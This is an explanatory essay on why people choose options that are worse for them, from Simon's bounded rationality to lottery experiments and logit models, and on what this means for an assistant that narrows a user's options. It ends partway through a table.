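# Human error in choosing between options, and what it means for an assistant that offers them

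## What does it mean to say that someone picked the wrong option?

People often fail to choose the option that is best for them, even by their own standards. Some of these errors look random, as when a person answers the same question differently the second time. Others go in the same direction every time. Economists and psychologists have documented such errors since the 1950s, and computer scientists have become interested because so much software now works as an assistant. A search engine, navigation app or chatbot narrows many options to a few and leaves the final choice to the user. Whether that helps depends on which errors the user would otherwise make, and therefore on what counts as an error, which economists still dispute.

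In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) describe a driver named Alice who can take the motorway, the ring road or the town road. The motorway suits her best and the town road least. One time in ten she mistakes the ring road for the best route, so when she decides alone she picks the motorway 90% of the time. If an app offers her only the motorway and the town road, she picks the motorway every time, because the app has removed the one route she confuses with it.

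Each route is an option, and the set of options Alice has when she chooses is her menu. Her utility for a route is a number for how good it is for her by her own standards, which may include tolls and scenery as well as travel time. These numbers are a way to write down which route is better for her and by how much, and she does not need to have them in her head.

Alice's one slip in ten is noise, meaning random variation in her choices that does not come from a change in the routes or in what is good for her. A systematic error is a mistake in a predictable direction, so it does not average out over repeated choices. If Alice always overestimated the traffic on the motorway, she would take the ring road every morning, and her choices would look consistent. A dominated option is one that is no better than another available option in any respect and worse in at least one. Suppose the town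 road is slower than the motorway, burns more fuel and is no better in any other way. An observer can tell that it is dominated without knowing how Alice weighs time against money.

### Good enough and best

Alice's problem is easy because she already has a short list of routes. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described what the standard theory of rational choice requires in harder cases. The chooser must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know which outcome each action leads to, or at least the probability of each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. In chess, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 because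 he looked only for moves that lead to a clearly won position.

People do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about the world and cannot calculate every consequence. Simon called choice under these limits bounded rationality. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes the two mechanisms he thought central, search and satisficing. People have to search for their options. They satisfice by forming a standard for how good an option they ought to find, then taking the first one that meets it. With experience, the standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

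Simon's 1955 example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. He must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. Simon worked out that a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers does best if he sets each day's acceptance price equal to what he can expect to get for the house if it doesn't sell that day and he acts optimally from then on. But this requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. A real seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

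Suppose the seller accepts $16,000 and a buyer offers $25,000 a week later. He sold to the wrong buyer if he is judged against the full list of offers, but he may have done well given what he knew and what he stood to lose by waiting. The economist Gary Becker counted any deviation from utility maximisation as irrational, and Simon noted that this made bounded rationality "irrationality" in Becker's terminology. The disagreement is partly about words. Still, anyone who claims that Alice erred by taking the first tolerable route has to decide whether to count the minutes she saved by not comparing routes. If those minutes count, she may have made no mistake, and an assistant that compares routes without taking her time or effort could still leave her better off.

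### Standards for calling a choice a mistake

The clearest cases are those in which someone picks a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, are sceptical of most talk of mistakes, but they accept an example from retail energy. In some markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and consumers often fail to buy from the cheapest. Some employees do much the same with health plans. An observer needs to know almost nothing about the buyer's tastes except that she would rather pay less, but does need a complete list of what matters to her about the options. If the more expensive supplier answers the telephone and the cheaper one does not, choosing the more expensive one is no longer clearly a mistake. Most choices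 also involve trade-offs, so a person can choose badly for years without ever picking a dominated option.

Contradiction is easier to find. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that Infante and colleagues discuss, some students said at what prices they would take money instead of a coffee mug. Others, who had just been given the mug, said at what prices they would sell it. The material stakes were identical, but the choosers' median valuation was $3.12 and the sellers' was $7.12. The experimenters had assigned the students at random, so a difference in taste between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. It would be hard to argue that the wording justifies valuing a mug at twice as much. But the contradiction doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

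Contradictions within one person, like those researchers find when they repeat a question, leave the same gap. They can also be harmless, since someone who is indifferent between two routes loses nothing by switching. Nor does consistency prove that someone chooses well, because Alice can misjudge the motorway traffic every morning without ever contradicting herself.

Some choices have a best answer that anyone with the means can check. As Simon observes, every chess position is objectively won, lost or drawn, so a player who turns a won position into a drawn one has made an error. Journey times and final bills allow the same kind of check, which can reveal a consistent bias that contradictions between a person's choices would miss, and can measure the loss. But the check has to measure what the person cares about. A driver who takes the slower road for the view has not made an error by arriving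 later. Hindsight can also mislead, since an accident that closes the motorway after Alice sets out makes her journey worse without making her decision any less sound.

The last standard is the chooser's own judgment after reflection. The classic example is a confession the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 about two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences contradict the axioms of rational choice that Savage had proposed.

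So he redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. Within each pair, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes. Only the other 11 make a difference, and on those the two pairs are identical. Seen this way, his two preferences were inconsistent. He reversed the one in the second pair and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

A person's own judgment, on reflection, that they chose wrongly has an authority that no outside observer's judgment has. It also applies to choices with trade-offs, where no option dominates. But fatigue, an experimenter's presence, or knowledge of how things turned out can distort that judgment, and it can be as noisy as the original choice.

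### Error, disagreement and change of taste

Suppose a navigation company has records of 100 trips between the same two places, 90 by the motorway and 10 by the ring road. At least three explanations fit these totals. The trips could all be Alice's, with her usual slips. They could come from 100 different drivers, ten of whom prefer the ring road. Or they could belong to one driver who preferred the motorway for the first 90 trips and then changed his mind.

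Song and colleagues use an example about films to distinguish noise from disagreement. If Alice likes horror and Bob likes comedies, their underlying rankings differ, however accurately each of them chooses. To tell noise from disagreement in data, an analyst has to follow individuals over repeated choices from the same menu. Timing then helps to tell noise from a change of taste, because mistakes are scattered through a person's record, while a new taste appears as a run of choices that differ from the earlier ones. Neither pattern is conclusive in a short record.

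Choices also change people's tastes. As Simon put it, a person does not know how much she likes cheese until she has eaten some. Part of what she gets from trying it is that information. A driver who takes the ring road once to see what it is like has a reason to, even if she never takes it again.

The distinction matters to anyone who decides which options to offer. If the company stops showing the ring road, it helps Alice in the case where she confuses it with the motorway. But it harms the ten drivers who wanted the ring road, and also the man whose taste changed, from the day he began to prefer it.

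### Whether there is a true preference to miss

So far Alice has had a settled ranking, and her mistakes have been departures from it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic doubted that people generally have one. In their best-known experiments, people compared a bet with a high chance of a modest win and a bet with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the first but set a higher selling price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the preference depends partly on how they are asked. If so, neither answer is the true preference, and neither is a mistake just because it differs from the other.

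Many behavioural economists instead treat choices that vary with irrelevant features of the situation as errors, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They object that it models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has given a psychological account of how that agent reasons.

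Infante and colleagues support this point with a thought experiment. Joe, in a cafeteria, takes the cream cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also flawless reasoning, memory and self-control and all available information. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a formula for turning these facts into a single ranking. If there is none, reasoning doesn't settle which to choose. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. Even if we insist that a rational agent must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, so it would not be a ranking Joe already had.

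Savage's correction therefore seems less secure. He settled the conflict between his first two choices by considering a third, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money and let that preference decide. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they also see no reason to think that his reasoning led to the only correct resolution.

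The argument against an inner agent is strong against anyone who claims to know what Joe really wants for lunch, but much weaker against dominance. A householder on the more expensive tariff can be mistaken without having an inner agent, because prices rank the tariffs independently of anything in her head, which is why Infante and colleagues accept that case. Reflective revision does not need an inner agent either, because the actual person sees a conflict between two things she accepts and decides which to give up. This supports a more modest claim than purification does, namely that she now stands by the new choice and disowns the old one, whether or not the new preference existed beforehand. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a related defence. It starts from structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, and rebuilds the idea of purified preferences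 without an inner agent.

### Letting people revise their choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested how often people disown a choice when they get the chance. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They counted a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person would not maintain the violation after understanding what the rule and her choices imply.

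Participants in the experiment first looked at abstract rules for choosing between money lotteries and decided whether to have each rule applied for them or to make the choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms of decision theory. The other six were their opposites, which no sensible person should want, and were there to catch participants who would agree to anything. Participants then answered 33 lottery questions, many of them taken from earlier studies because people tend to violate the axioms when answering them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the lotteries they had picked, and could change the lottery choice, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

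About 85% of participants endorsed each standard rule, while roughly 10% endorsed the opposite rules. Those who had endorsed a standard rule still broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. When a lottery choice conflicted with a standard rule they had endorsed, participants changed the choice in 47% of the 468 cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. With the opposite rules, they dropped the rule more often (35%) than they changed the choice (20%).

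The average conceals large differences between the rules.

| Rule | Requirement | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | Give the same answer to the same question | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
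| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both leaves your choice the same | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves your choice the same | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed these data rule by rule, accounting for repeated observations from the same person. It found that people revised towards a standard rule more often than towards its opposite only for the rules on irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The paper's own experiment, with 451 online participants, tested only the rule on irrelevant alternatives and found the same pattern as the original, with smaller effects.

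For some of the other rules, the comparison rests on little data. Participants in the original study produced only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency, so the failure to find a difference there means little. The evidence on independence is firmer. In an online version that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran with 500 people, participants changed their lottery choice in 31% of conflicts with the independence rule and 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Some of those changes must come from a general willingness to go along with whatever rule is on the screen.

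Dominance is the awkward case because 90% of participants endorsed it, more than any other rule, yet 85% of those who did broke it at least once, and they let about half of their violations stand after reading an explanation. Fatigue may account for some of this. In a version of the experiment in which declining a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unrevised at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Bayle and colleagues also suggest complexity, since the rules that people corrected least involve compound lotteries, where violations are hard to see even with help.

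On that reading, a person who keeps a dominated lottery has still made a mistake and has failed to see it on reflection. This explanation is less convincing for violations of independence. In a 2024 experiment that Bayle and colleagues cite, Humphrey and Kruse gave people Savage's arguments for independence, and the violations persisted. Those people may have understood the rule and not wanted to follow it.

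## Do people change their answer when asked again, and is that a mistake?

People often change their answer when a researcher repeats a question, even if the options are the same. Most experiments on this use lotteries, meaning gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. The experimenter repeats questions without warning and asks others in between. In many of these experiments, participants see no results until the end, so they learn nothing that would justify a new answer. The experimenter also pays them for only one randomly drawn question, so they cannot build up a collection of different gambles by varying their answers.

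Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, describe a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people each of ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with decoy questions in between. A large fraction of them gave different answers to the same question. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had reported in 1951 that choices between gambles varied more when the gambles were closer in expected value, the average amount a gamble would pay over many plays. John Hey and Chris Orme also found switching in risky choices in 1994, and several other teams have found it too.

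How common switching looks depends on how one counts it. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs, four times per pair. Nearly all the students (97%) switched on at least one pair, but on average they gave the same answer all four times on 81% of the pairs. The 81% is the better guide to how noisy people are, because the 97% would rise with the number of pairs even if nobody became noisier.

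### Counting errors with lines

When someone switches between lotteries, an observer usually cannot tell which answer was wrong, because that depends on how much risk the person wants to take. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, avoided this problem by paying people according to the length of the line they chose. Their 113 participants looked at two lines, one at a time, and could go back and forth for as long as they liked before picking one. The longer line always measured 240 pixels, about 11 centimetres. If the computer drew a trial for payment, picking the longer line earned $10, and picking the shorter one earned 33 cents less for each pixel of difference. Participants saw each of 12 pairs five times in this form, and the repetition was hard to notice.

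The table shows six of the pairs. The last column shows the average loss per choice, which is the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error.

| Difference in length | Picked the shorter line | Cost of that error | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50% | $0.33 | $0.17 |
| 3 pixels | 40% | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 7 pixels | 26% | $2.33 | $0.60 |
| 11 pixels | 15% | $3.67 | $0.55 |
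| 20 pixels | 4% | $6.67 | $0.24 |
| 30 pixels | 1% | $10.00 | $0.14 |

Errors become gradually rarer as the difference grows, with no threshold above which people always see the difference and below which they guess. As a result, people make most of their errors when a wrong choice loses little. The average loss peaks at a difference of 7 pixels, which is large enough to matter but which participants still missed a quarter of the time. The average loss is smaller for the closest pair, even though participants did no better than chance on it.

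Two related experiments make it unlikely that participants went wrong because they overlooked the best option or did not try. In *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, Duffy and Smith (2020) gave 112 people two to six lines to choose from. Participants picked the longest line 96% of the time when the next longest was 31 pixels shorter, 75% when it was 11 pixels shorter and 39% when it was 1 pixel shorter. In 99% of the errors, they had looked at the longest line and still picked another. They had found the best option and misjudged it, whereas Simon's satisficers can miss it because they stop searching before they reach it. When the difference was 11 pixels, participants picked the longest line between four and six times as often as the second longest, whether they had two lines to choose from or six.

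Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, doubled the pay rate in half of the trials. In those trials, their 119 participants put in more effort, taking longer and looking back and forth more often, but they were no more accurate. Participants were also slightly more likely to pick the line on the left, which is a small systematic error in addition to their random errors.

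These experiments show that noise alone can make people switch, most often when the options are close. But the setting is unusually simple, because only the length of the lines matters and anyone who wants money wants the longer one. Someone choosing between two lotteries or two routes has to trade one good thing against another, and might have a reason to pick each some of the time.

### Switching on purpose

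Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people have such a reason. In January 2013 they had 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, choose repeatedly between ten pairs of lotteries. The roll of a four-sided die determined how many tokens each lottery paid, and each token was worth five cents. In three pairs, one lottery dominated the other. In three "easy" pairs, neither lottery dominated, but one was clearly better. In the four "hard" pairs, each lottery was attractive in its own way. Here are an easy pair and a hard one, with the tokens paid for each side of the die.

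| Pair | Lottery | Side A | Side B | Side C | Side D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 96 | 34.5 |
| Easy | 2 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Hard | 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Hard | 2 | 32 | 45 | 45 | 56 | 44.5 |

In the easy pair, most people would take the certain 85 tokens over a one-in-four chance of 96 and very little otherwise. In the hard pair, one option has a higher average but carries a risk of getting only 10.

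In the first part of the experiment, participants chose between each pair of lotteries three times, with other questions in between and no warning that the pairs would repeat. They also saw each pair a fourth time, when they could instead pay one token to have the computer toss a coin and assign them one of the two lotteries. Later, the experimenters told them that each question would come three times, then gave them seven of the pairs again, each three times in a row.

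When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of participants switched at least once. Between 39% and 51% switched on each hard pair, but no more than 6% did so on any other pair. When the repetitions came in a row, 71% still switched at least once, again almost always on hard pairs. And 29% paid for the coin toss at least once.

Agranov and Ortoleva compare three explanations. A person may pick her favourite each time, but her favourite may change with her mood or with what comes to mind. She may have a stable ranking but sometimes misjudge which option ranks higher. Or she may switch deliberately because she prefers a mix of the two to either one alone.

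They argue that consecutive repetitions separate the deliberate switchers from the rest. A participant who sees the same question again a few seconds later should be in the same mood as before and has no reason to work out the answer again, so if she switches, she probably means to. On this reasoning, changing tastes or error can explain the 23% of participants who switched only when the repetitions were far apart, but not the 61% who switched in both conditions while sticking to one answer on the dominance pairs. Another 6% never switched, and 10% fitted none of these patterns.

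The argument assumes that tastes stay the same between consecutive questions and that people do not re-evaluate the options. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test is not decisive if each question brings a new random disturbance, even when the person knows it is the same question. They have some evidence that participants did not re-evaluate. When a hard question was asked three times in a row, participants took a median of 7 seconds to answer it the first time and 2 seconds after that, which is about the time it takes to move the mouse. They answered repetitions of a dominance pair, where the answer was obvious, just as quickly.

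The participants' own accounts also support the explanation that people switch deliberately. Of those who switched in the consecutive questions, 79% wrote afterwards that they did so on purpose, 12% wrote that they changed their minds, and nobody called it a mistake. Most of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options."

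### Why anyone would hedge

That participant's reasoning is odd, because the experimenters paid for only one of these questions. If the payment comes from one of three questions in which someone picks the risky lottery twice and the safe one once, she receives only one of the lotteries, with a two-thirds chance that it is the risky one. In the standard theory, a person values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If one lottery has an expected utility of 10 and the other of 8, any mixture of them falls in between, so she would do better to choose the first every time.

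A preference for mixing makes sense for someone unsure how cautious to be. Suppose one lottery is worth 60 tokens to her and the other 40 on a bold view of risk, and the values are reversed on a timid view. If she judges each lottery by the less favourable view, both are worth 40. A coin toss between them is worth more than 40 on either view, so she prefers the toss. Agranov and Ortoleva use a model of this kind, which also predicts that people who like to mix should tend to make the combination of choices that Allais devised. Participants who made such choices were more likely to switch in the consecutive questions, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

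Whether deliberate switching is a mistake depends on the standard used. Savage decided that his own Allais-type choices were an error and changed one of them. Someone who accepts his reasoning would also call a wish to mix lotteries an error, even if it is deliberate. But by the standard of reflective judgment, a person who knows what she is doing and stands by it has not made a mistake. Most of the participants who changed their answer when a question was repeated in a row described their behaviour that way.

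People also switch when the stakes are larger and when the options are not lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 students at the California Institute of Technology to choose between the hard pair in the table three times in a row, with prizes ten times as large, and half of them switched. In a choice between $12 now plus $10 in two weeks and $3 now plus $22 in two weeks, 34% of 47 students switched. In a choice between an equal split of money among three people and an unequal split that gave more to the chooser and more in total, 42% of 57 students switched.

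### Are hard choices just close ones?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think ordinary switching has a simpler cause. On this view, people misjudge options that are nearly as good as each other, as they misjudge lines of nearly the same length, so switching depends on the strength of preference, meaning the size of the utility difference between the two options. Agranov and Ortoleva had considered this explanation and rejected it, because they could learn little about who switched from differences in expected utility once they had accounted for whether a pair was easy or hard.

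Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the easy and hard labels already reflect the difference in utility between the options. The two lotteries in an easy pair differ by 15 to 60 tokens in expected value, and those in a hard pair by at most 7.25, with no pairs in between. Agranov and Ortoleva had also used a pilot study to choose the pairs, and counted as hard those on which people split evenly and took a long time to decide, as people do when two options are close. So no one can tell from a statistical analysis of these pairs whether people switch because a choice is hard or because the options are close.

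The Zurich experiment included seven of the original pairs and 30 new ones, most of which lay between the easy and hard extremes. Participants also saw another 20 pairs only once, and the researchers used those choices to estimate how much risk each person liked. They could therefore calculate each person's utility differences from one set of choices and use them to predict switching in another. Participants switched more on the pairs where the estimated difference was smaller, and the correlation across the 37 pairs was strong (0.71).

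This result could come from either error or changing tastes. If Alice's liking for scenery varied from day to day, she too would switch mostly between routes she liked about equally. But the experiment also tested directly for deliberate mixing. After the repeated choices, participants chose one of five urns for each pair of lotteries. Each urn held four balls, each ball stood for one of the two lotteries, and a random draw would decide which lottery they got. The urns covered every possible proportion, from four balls for one lottery to four for the other. Someone who had chosen the risky lottery once and the safe one three times because they wanted a mixture could now pick the urn with exactly that mixture.

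Participants chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total, but their earlier choices had matched its proportions in only 15% of those cases. An exact match is a demanding test, since someone who wants an even mixture and tosses a fair coin for each of four choices will pick each option twice only 37.5% of the time. But even if participants had tossed a coin weighted to match their urn at every repetition, about 40% of the cases should have matched, and about a quarter should have shown no switching at all. In the experiment 61% showed none, so most of the people who chose a mixture when they were offered one had not been mixing their repeated choices.

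Switching answers and choosing a mixed urn are still related. Participants later chose a mixed urn for about half of the pairs on which they had switched, compared with 19% of the pairs on which they had not. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that both happen because the two options are close, and people who can barely tell them apart will answer inconsistently and be happy to let chance decide.

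### Halving the prizes and charging for the coin

Their second experiment tested whether people would leave more choices to chance if the options were closer in value. The 225 online participants saw the same 37 pairs twice, once with the original prizes and once with a "tax" that halved every prize. For the hard pair in the table above, the tax cuts the difference between the averages from 5.5 points to 2.75. Participants could choose either lottery or a free coin toss. They chose the coin toss 4.7% of the time without the tax and 5.5% with it.

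The increase is statistically reliable but small, and closeness may not fully explain it. Halving the prizes also halves what a person can lose by not thinking. Participants took the coin on 8.7% of the taxed easy pairs but only 4.7% of the untaxed hard pairs, even though the hard pairs were still closer in expected value. Some participants appear to have tossed the coin because they no longer thought the choice was worth the trouble.

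In the third experiment, 221 people faced seven of Agranov and Ortoleva's pairs eight times each. In four of the repetitions they could also choose a coin toss, which was either free or cost £0.10, £0.30 or £0.50. They took the free coin 11.9% of the time and a paid one 4.5% of the time. The 29% reported in the original experiment is a different measure, the share of people who paid for a coin at least once. In the new experiment 56 of the 221 participants did so, or 25%, which is close to the earlier result. In both experiments, then, a minority of people were willing to pay for a coin toss, and in the new one they rarely did.

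Their participants' explanations also differed from those in Los Angeles. About 90% had noticed that some pairs came up again, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 people who said they had not, 12 described changing their minds and 10 described hedging. These answers fit error better than a general wish to vary their choices, though people do not always know why they chose as they did. The Los Angeles participants had been told in advance that each question would come three times, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that telling people this may lead them to think the experimenter expects varied answers.

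They accept, however, that some people like to randomise when the chance to do so is explicit and obvious, and they find the switching between consecutive repeats of a question convincing evidence of this. None of their own experiments repeated a question in a row. They can explain such switching without deliberate mixing if the brain evaluates the options afresh each time, and they attribute the fast answers to familiarity, but they acknowledge that the response times cannot establish whether the switching is deliberate. In the third experiment, they found no reliable link between how close the options were and use of the coin, or between a person's use of the coin and how often that person switched.

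The dominance pairs are harder to explain by closeness alone. One of them offered a choice between 103 tokens for sure and 98 for sure, a smaller difference in expected value than in most of the hard pairs. Only 4 of the 103 participants in Zurich ever changed their answer to it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that the most common models of noisy choice, which add a random error to the utility of each option, wrongly predict frequent mistakes here. People evidently notice that one lottery is better whatever the die shows, and don't need to weigh the two. So the difference in utility predicts errors well only when the options involve a trade-off.

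Outside the laboratory, applicants to German medical schools have had to submit several rankings of universities at once, knowing that only one would count. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) found that 14% of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other. It is unclear from the rankings alone whether those applicants were hedging or careless. In the same researchers' classroom experiments, 28% of participants were inconsistent when a choice came up repeatedly, while 53% took an explicit option to randomise in a different experiment. This again suggests that inconsistency across repeated choices and deliberate randomising are different behaviours.

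People are also inconsistent about when to leave a choice to chance, so even choosing a free coin toss is a poor sign of a settled wish to randomise. In the 2024 line experiment, Duffy and Smith also showed participants every pair five times with a free coin toss as a third option. In 518 cases, a participant used the coin at least once for a given pair, but in only three of those cases the participant used it all five times.

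The evidence favours error, or fluctuating tastes, as the main cause of switching when people are asked the same question again after a gap and without warning. Deliberate mixing is a better explanation when people know they are answering the same question several times. Most everyday choices fall between these two cases. Alice knows she will drive to work again tomorrow, but she does not plan the week's drives together, as someone might plan their answers to a question asked three times.

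### What switching implies for help

Suppose an assistant has a record of Alice taking the motorway nine times and the ring road once. Leaving the ring road out of the options it offers helps her if that trip was an error, but not if her tastes vary. It also doesn't help if she takes the ring road now and then on purpose, because the assistant would be removing an option she wants.

The lottery experiments probably understate how often people have a good reason to switch. Because the experimenter pays for only one answer, participants can switch to hedge but not to enjoy variety. Someone who has pasta on Monday and fish on Tuesday may like each meal better for not having had it the day before. Neither camp's experiments measure this motive, and an assistant that treated every departure from a person's usual lunch as noise would make that person's meals worse.

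Where switching does come from error, the line experiment indicates that correction helps most when the difference between the options is moderate. When they are nearly equal, the person loses almost nothing by picking the wrong one, and when they are far apart, she rarely picks the wrong one. With nearly equal options, an assistant might still save her time. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants spent a median of 10 seconds on a hard pair when they first saw it, compared with 4 seconds on an easy one, and some of them might have been glad to hear that it hardly mattered which option they took.

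Dominated options are the safest to remove, since people rarely switch to them on purpose or pay for a coin toss that might assign them one. But an assistant adds little by removing an option that is obviously worse, and is more useful when the dominance is hard to see. In these experiments, a plain table listed the prizes and almost everyone avoided the dominated lottery. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, however, picked dominated lotteries, some of them in questions where the dominance was much less obvious.

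When an assistant cannot tell why someone switched, it can point out the inconsistency and leave the decision to them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who saw that they had given different answers to the same question usually changed one of them. But they had all first agreed that they wanted to be consistent, and someone who switches for variety would have had good reason not to agree to that.

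## How do models turn noise into choice probabilities?

A record of Alice's trips shows only how often she takes each route when all three are available. To predict what she would do if an assistant removed one, an analyst needs a model of how her errors arise. The most widely used is the random utility model, in which a person picks the option whose utility plus a random error is highest.

Suppose the motorway has a utility of 2 for Alice, the ring road 1 and the town road 0. When she chooses, she has only an estimate for each route, equal to its true utility plus an error, and she takes the route with the highest estimate. If this morning's errors are −0.4 for the motorway, +0.9 for the ring road and +0.2 for the town road, her estimates are 1.6, 1.9 and 0.2, and she takes the ring road. Her errors vary from morning to morning, so the probability that she takes the ring road is the share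 of mornings on which its estimate is highest.

Only differences in utility matter, since adding 5 to every option's utility would not change any choice. To get probabilities, the analyst also has to assume a distribution for the errors.

### Normal errors and Gumbel errors

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Economists call the resulting model probit. If two options have utilities u₁ and u₂, and their errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the probability of picking the first is

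P(1 over 2) = Φ((u₁ − u₂) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 comes in because the difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of either one. Thurstone held the assumption loosely. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes a passage in which he suggested trying triangular and other distributions to see which fitted best.

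Another psychologist, Duncan Luce, started in 1959 from the choice probabilities themselves. His choice axiom states that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available. If Alice takes the motorway 2.7 times as often as the ring road when the town road is open, she also does so when the town road is closed.

This is enough to determine the form of the model. Give the town road a score of 1, and give each other route a score equal to the number of times Alice takes it for every time she takes the town road. Because the ratios never change, the probability of a route on any menu is its score divided by the total score of the routes on that menu. One can write each score as the exponential of a utility divided by a positive number s, the noise scale. The result is the logit rule:

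P(i) = exp(uᵢ/s) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/s),

where the sum covers every option on the menu.

Holman and Marley later found that errors following the Gumbel distribution produce the same rule. In this distribution, the probability that an error falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/s)), and the curve has a longer tail on the right. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes two useful properties of the distribution.

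The highest of several Gumbel estimates also follows a Gumbel distribution. The probability that all the estimates are below x is the product of their separate probabilities, and this product has the same form as the probability for a single option with utility s × log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/s). The difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, so option A beats option B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/s)).

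Together, these properties reduce a menu of any length to a comparison between one option and the best of the rest. With a noise scale of 1, the ring road and the town road act together like a single route with a utility of log(e¹ + e⁰), or 1.31. The motorway's utility is 0.69 higher, so Alice takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.69)), about 66.5%. The logit rule gives the same figure directly.

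For pairs of options, the analyst's choice of error distribution hardly changes the probabilities. If the difference between two normal errors has a standard deviation of 1.7, probit gives the motorway a 72% chance against the ring road and an 88% chance against the town road. The logit rule with a noise scale of 1 gives 73% and 88%. But with more than a few options, probit requires difficult integrals or simulation, while the logit rule still takes one line of arithmetic.

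Yellott proved that when people also choose from menus of three, Gumbel errors are the only ones that always satisfy Luce's axiom, provided the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. He also gave a reason to find Gumbel errors plausible, using the example of someone who may take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. It seems reasonable that her chance of taking coffee should be the same if the table has ten identical servings of each drink, and only Gumbel errors guarantee this. If every serving has its own error, the highest of ten Gumbel estimates is just as variable as a single estimate, and it is higher on average by the same amount for each drink. The highest of ten normal estimates is less variable than a single one, so with normal errors she would take her favourite drink more often from the larger table.

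### Removing a route

The logit rule gives the following results for Alice's utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at three noise scales. The average loss is the utility she gives up per trip by not always taking the motorway. She loses 1 on each trip by the ring road and 2 on each trip by the town road.

| Noise scale | Motorway | Ring road | Town road | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.15 |
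| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.68 |

As the noise scale approaches zero, Alice takes the motorway every time. As it grows without limit, she chooses at random and loses 1 per trip on average.

The next table shows what happens when an assistant removes one of the two inferior routes.

| Noise scale | Ring road removed: takes motorway | Average loss | Town road removed: takes motorway | Average loss |
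|---|---|---|---|---|
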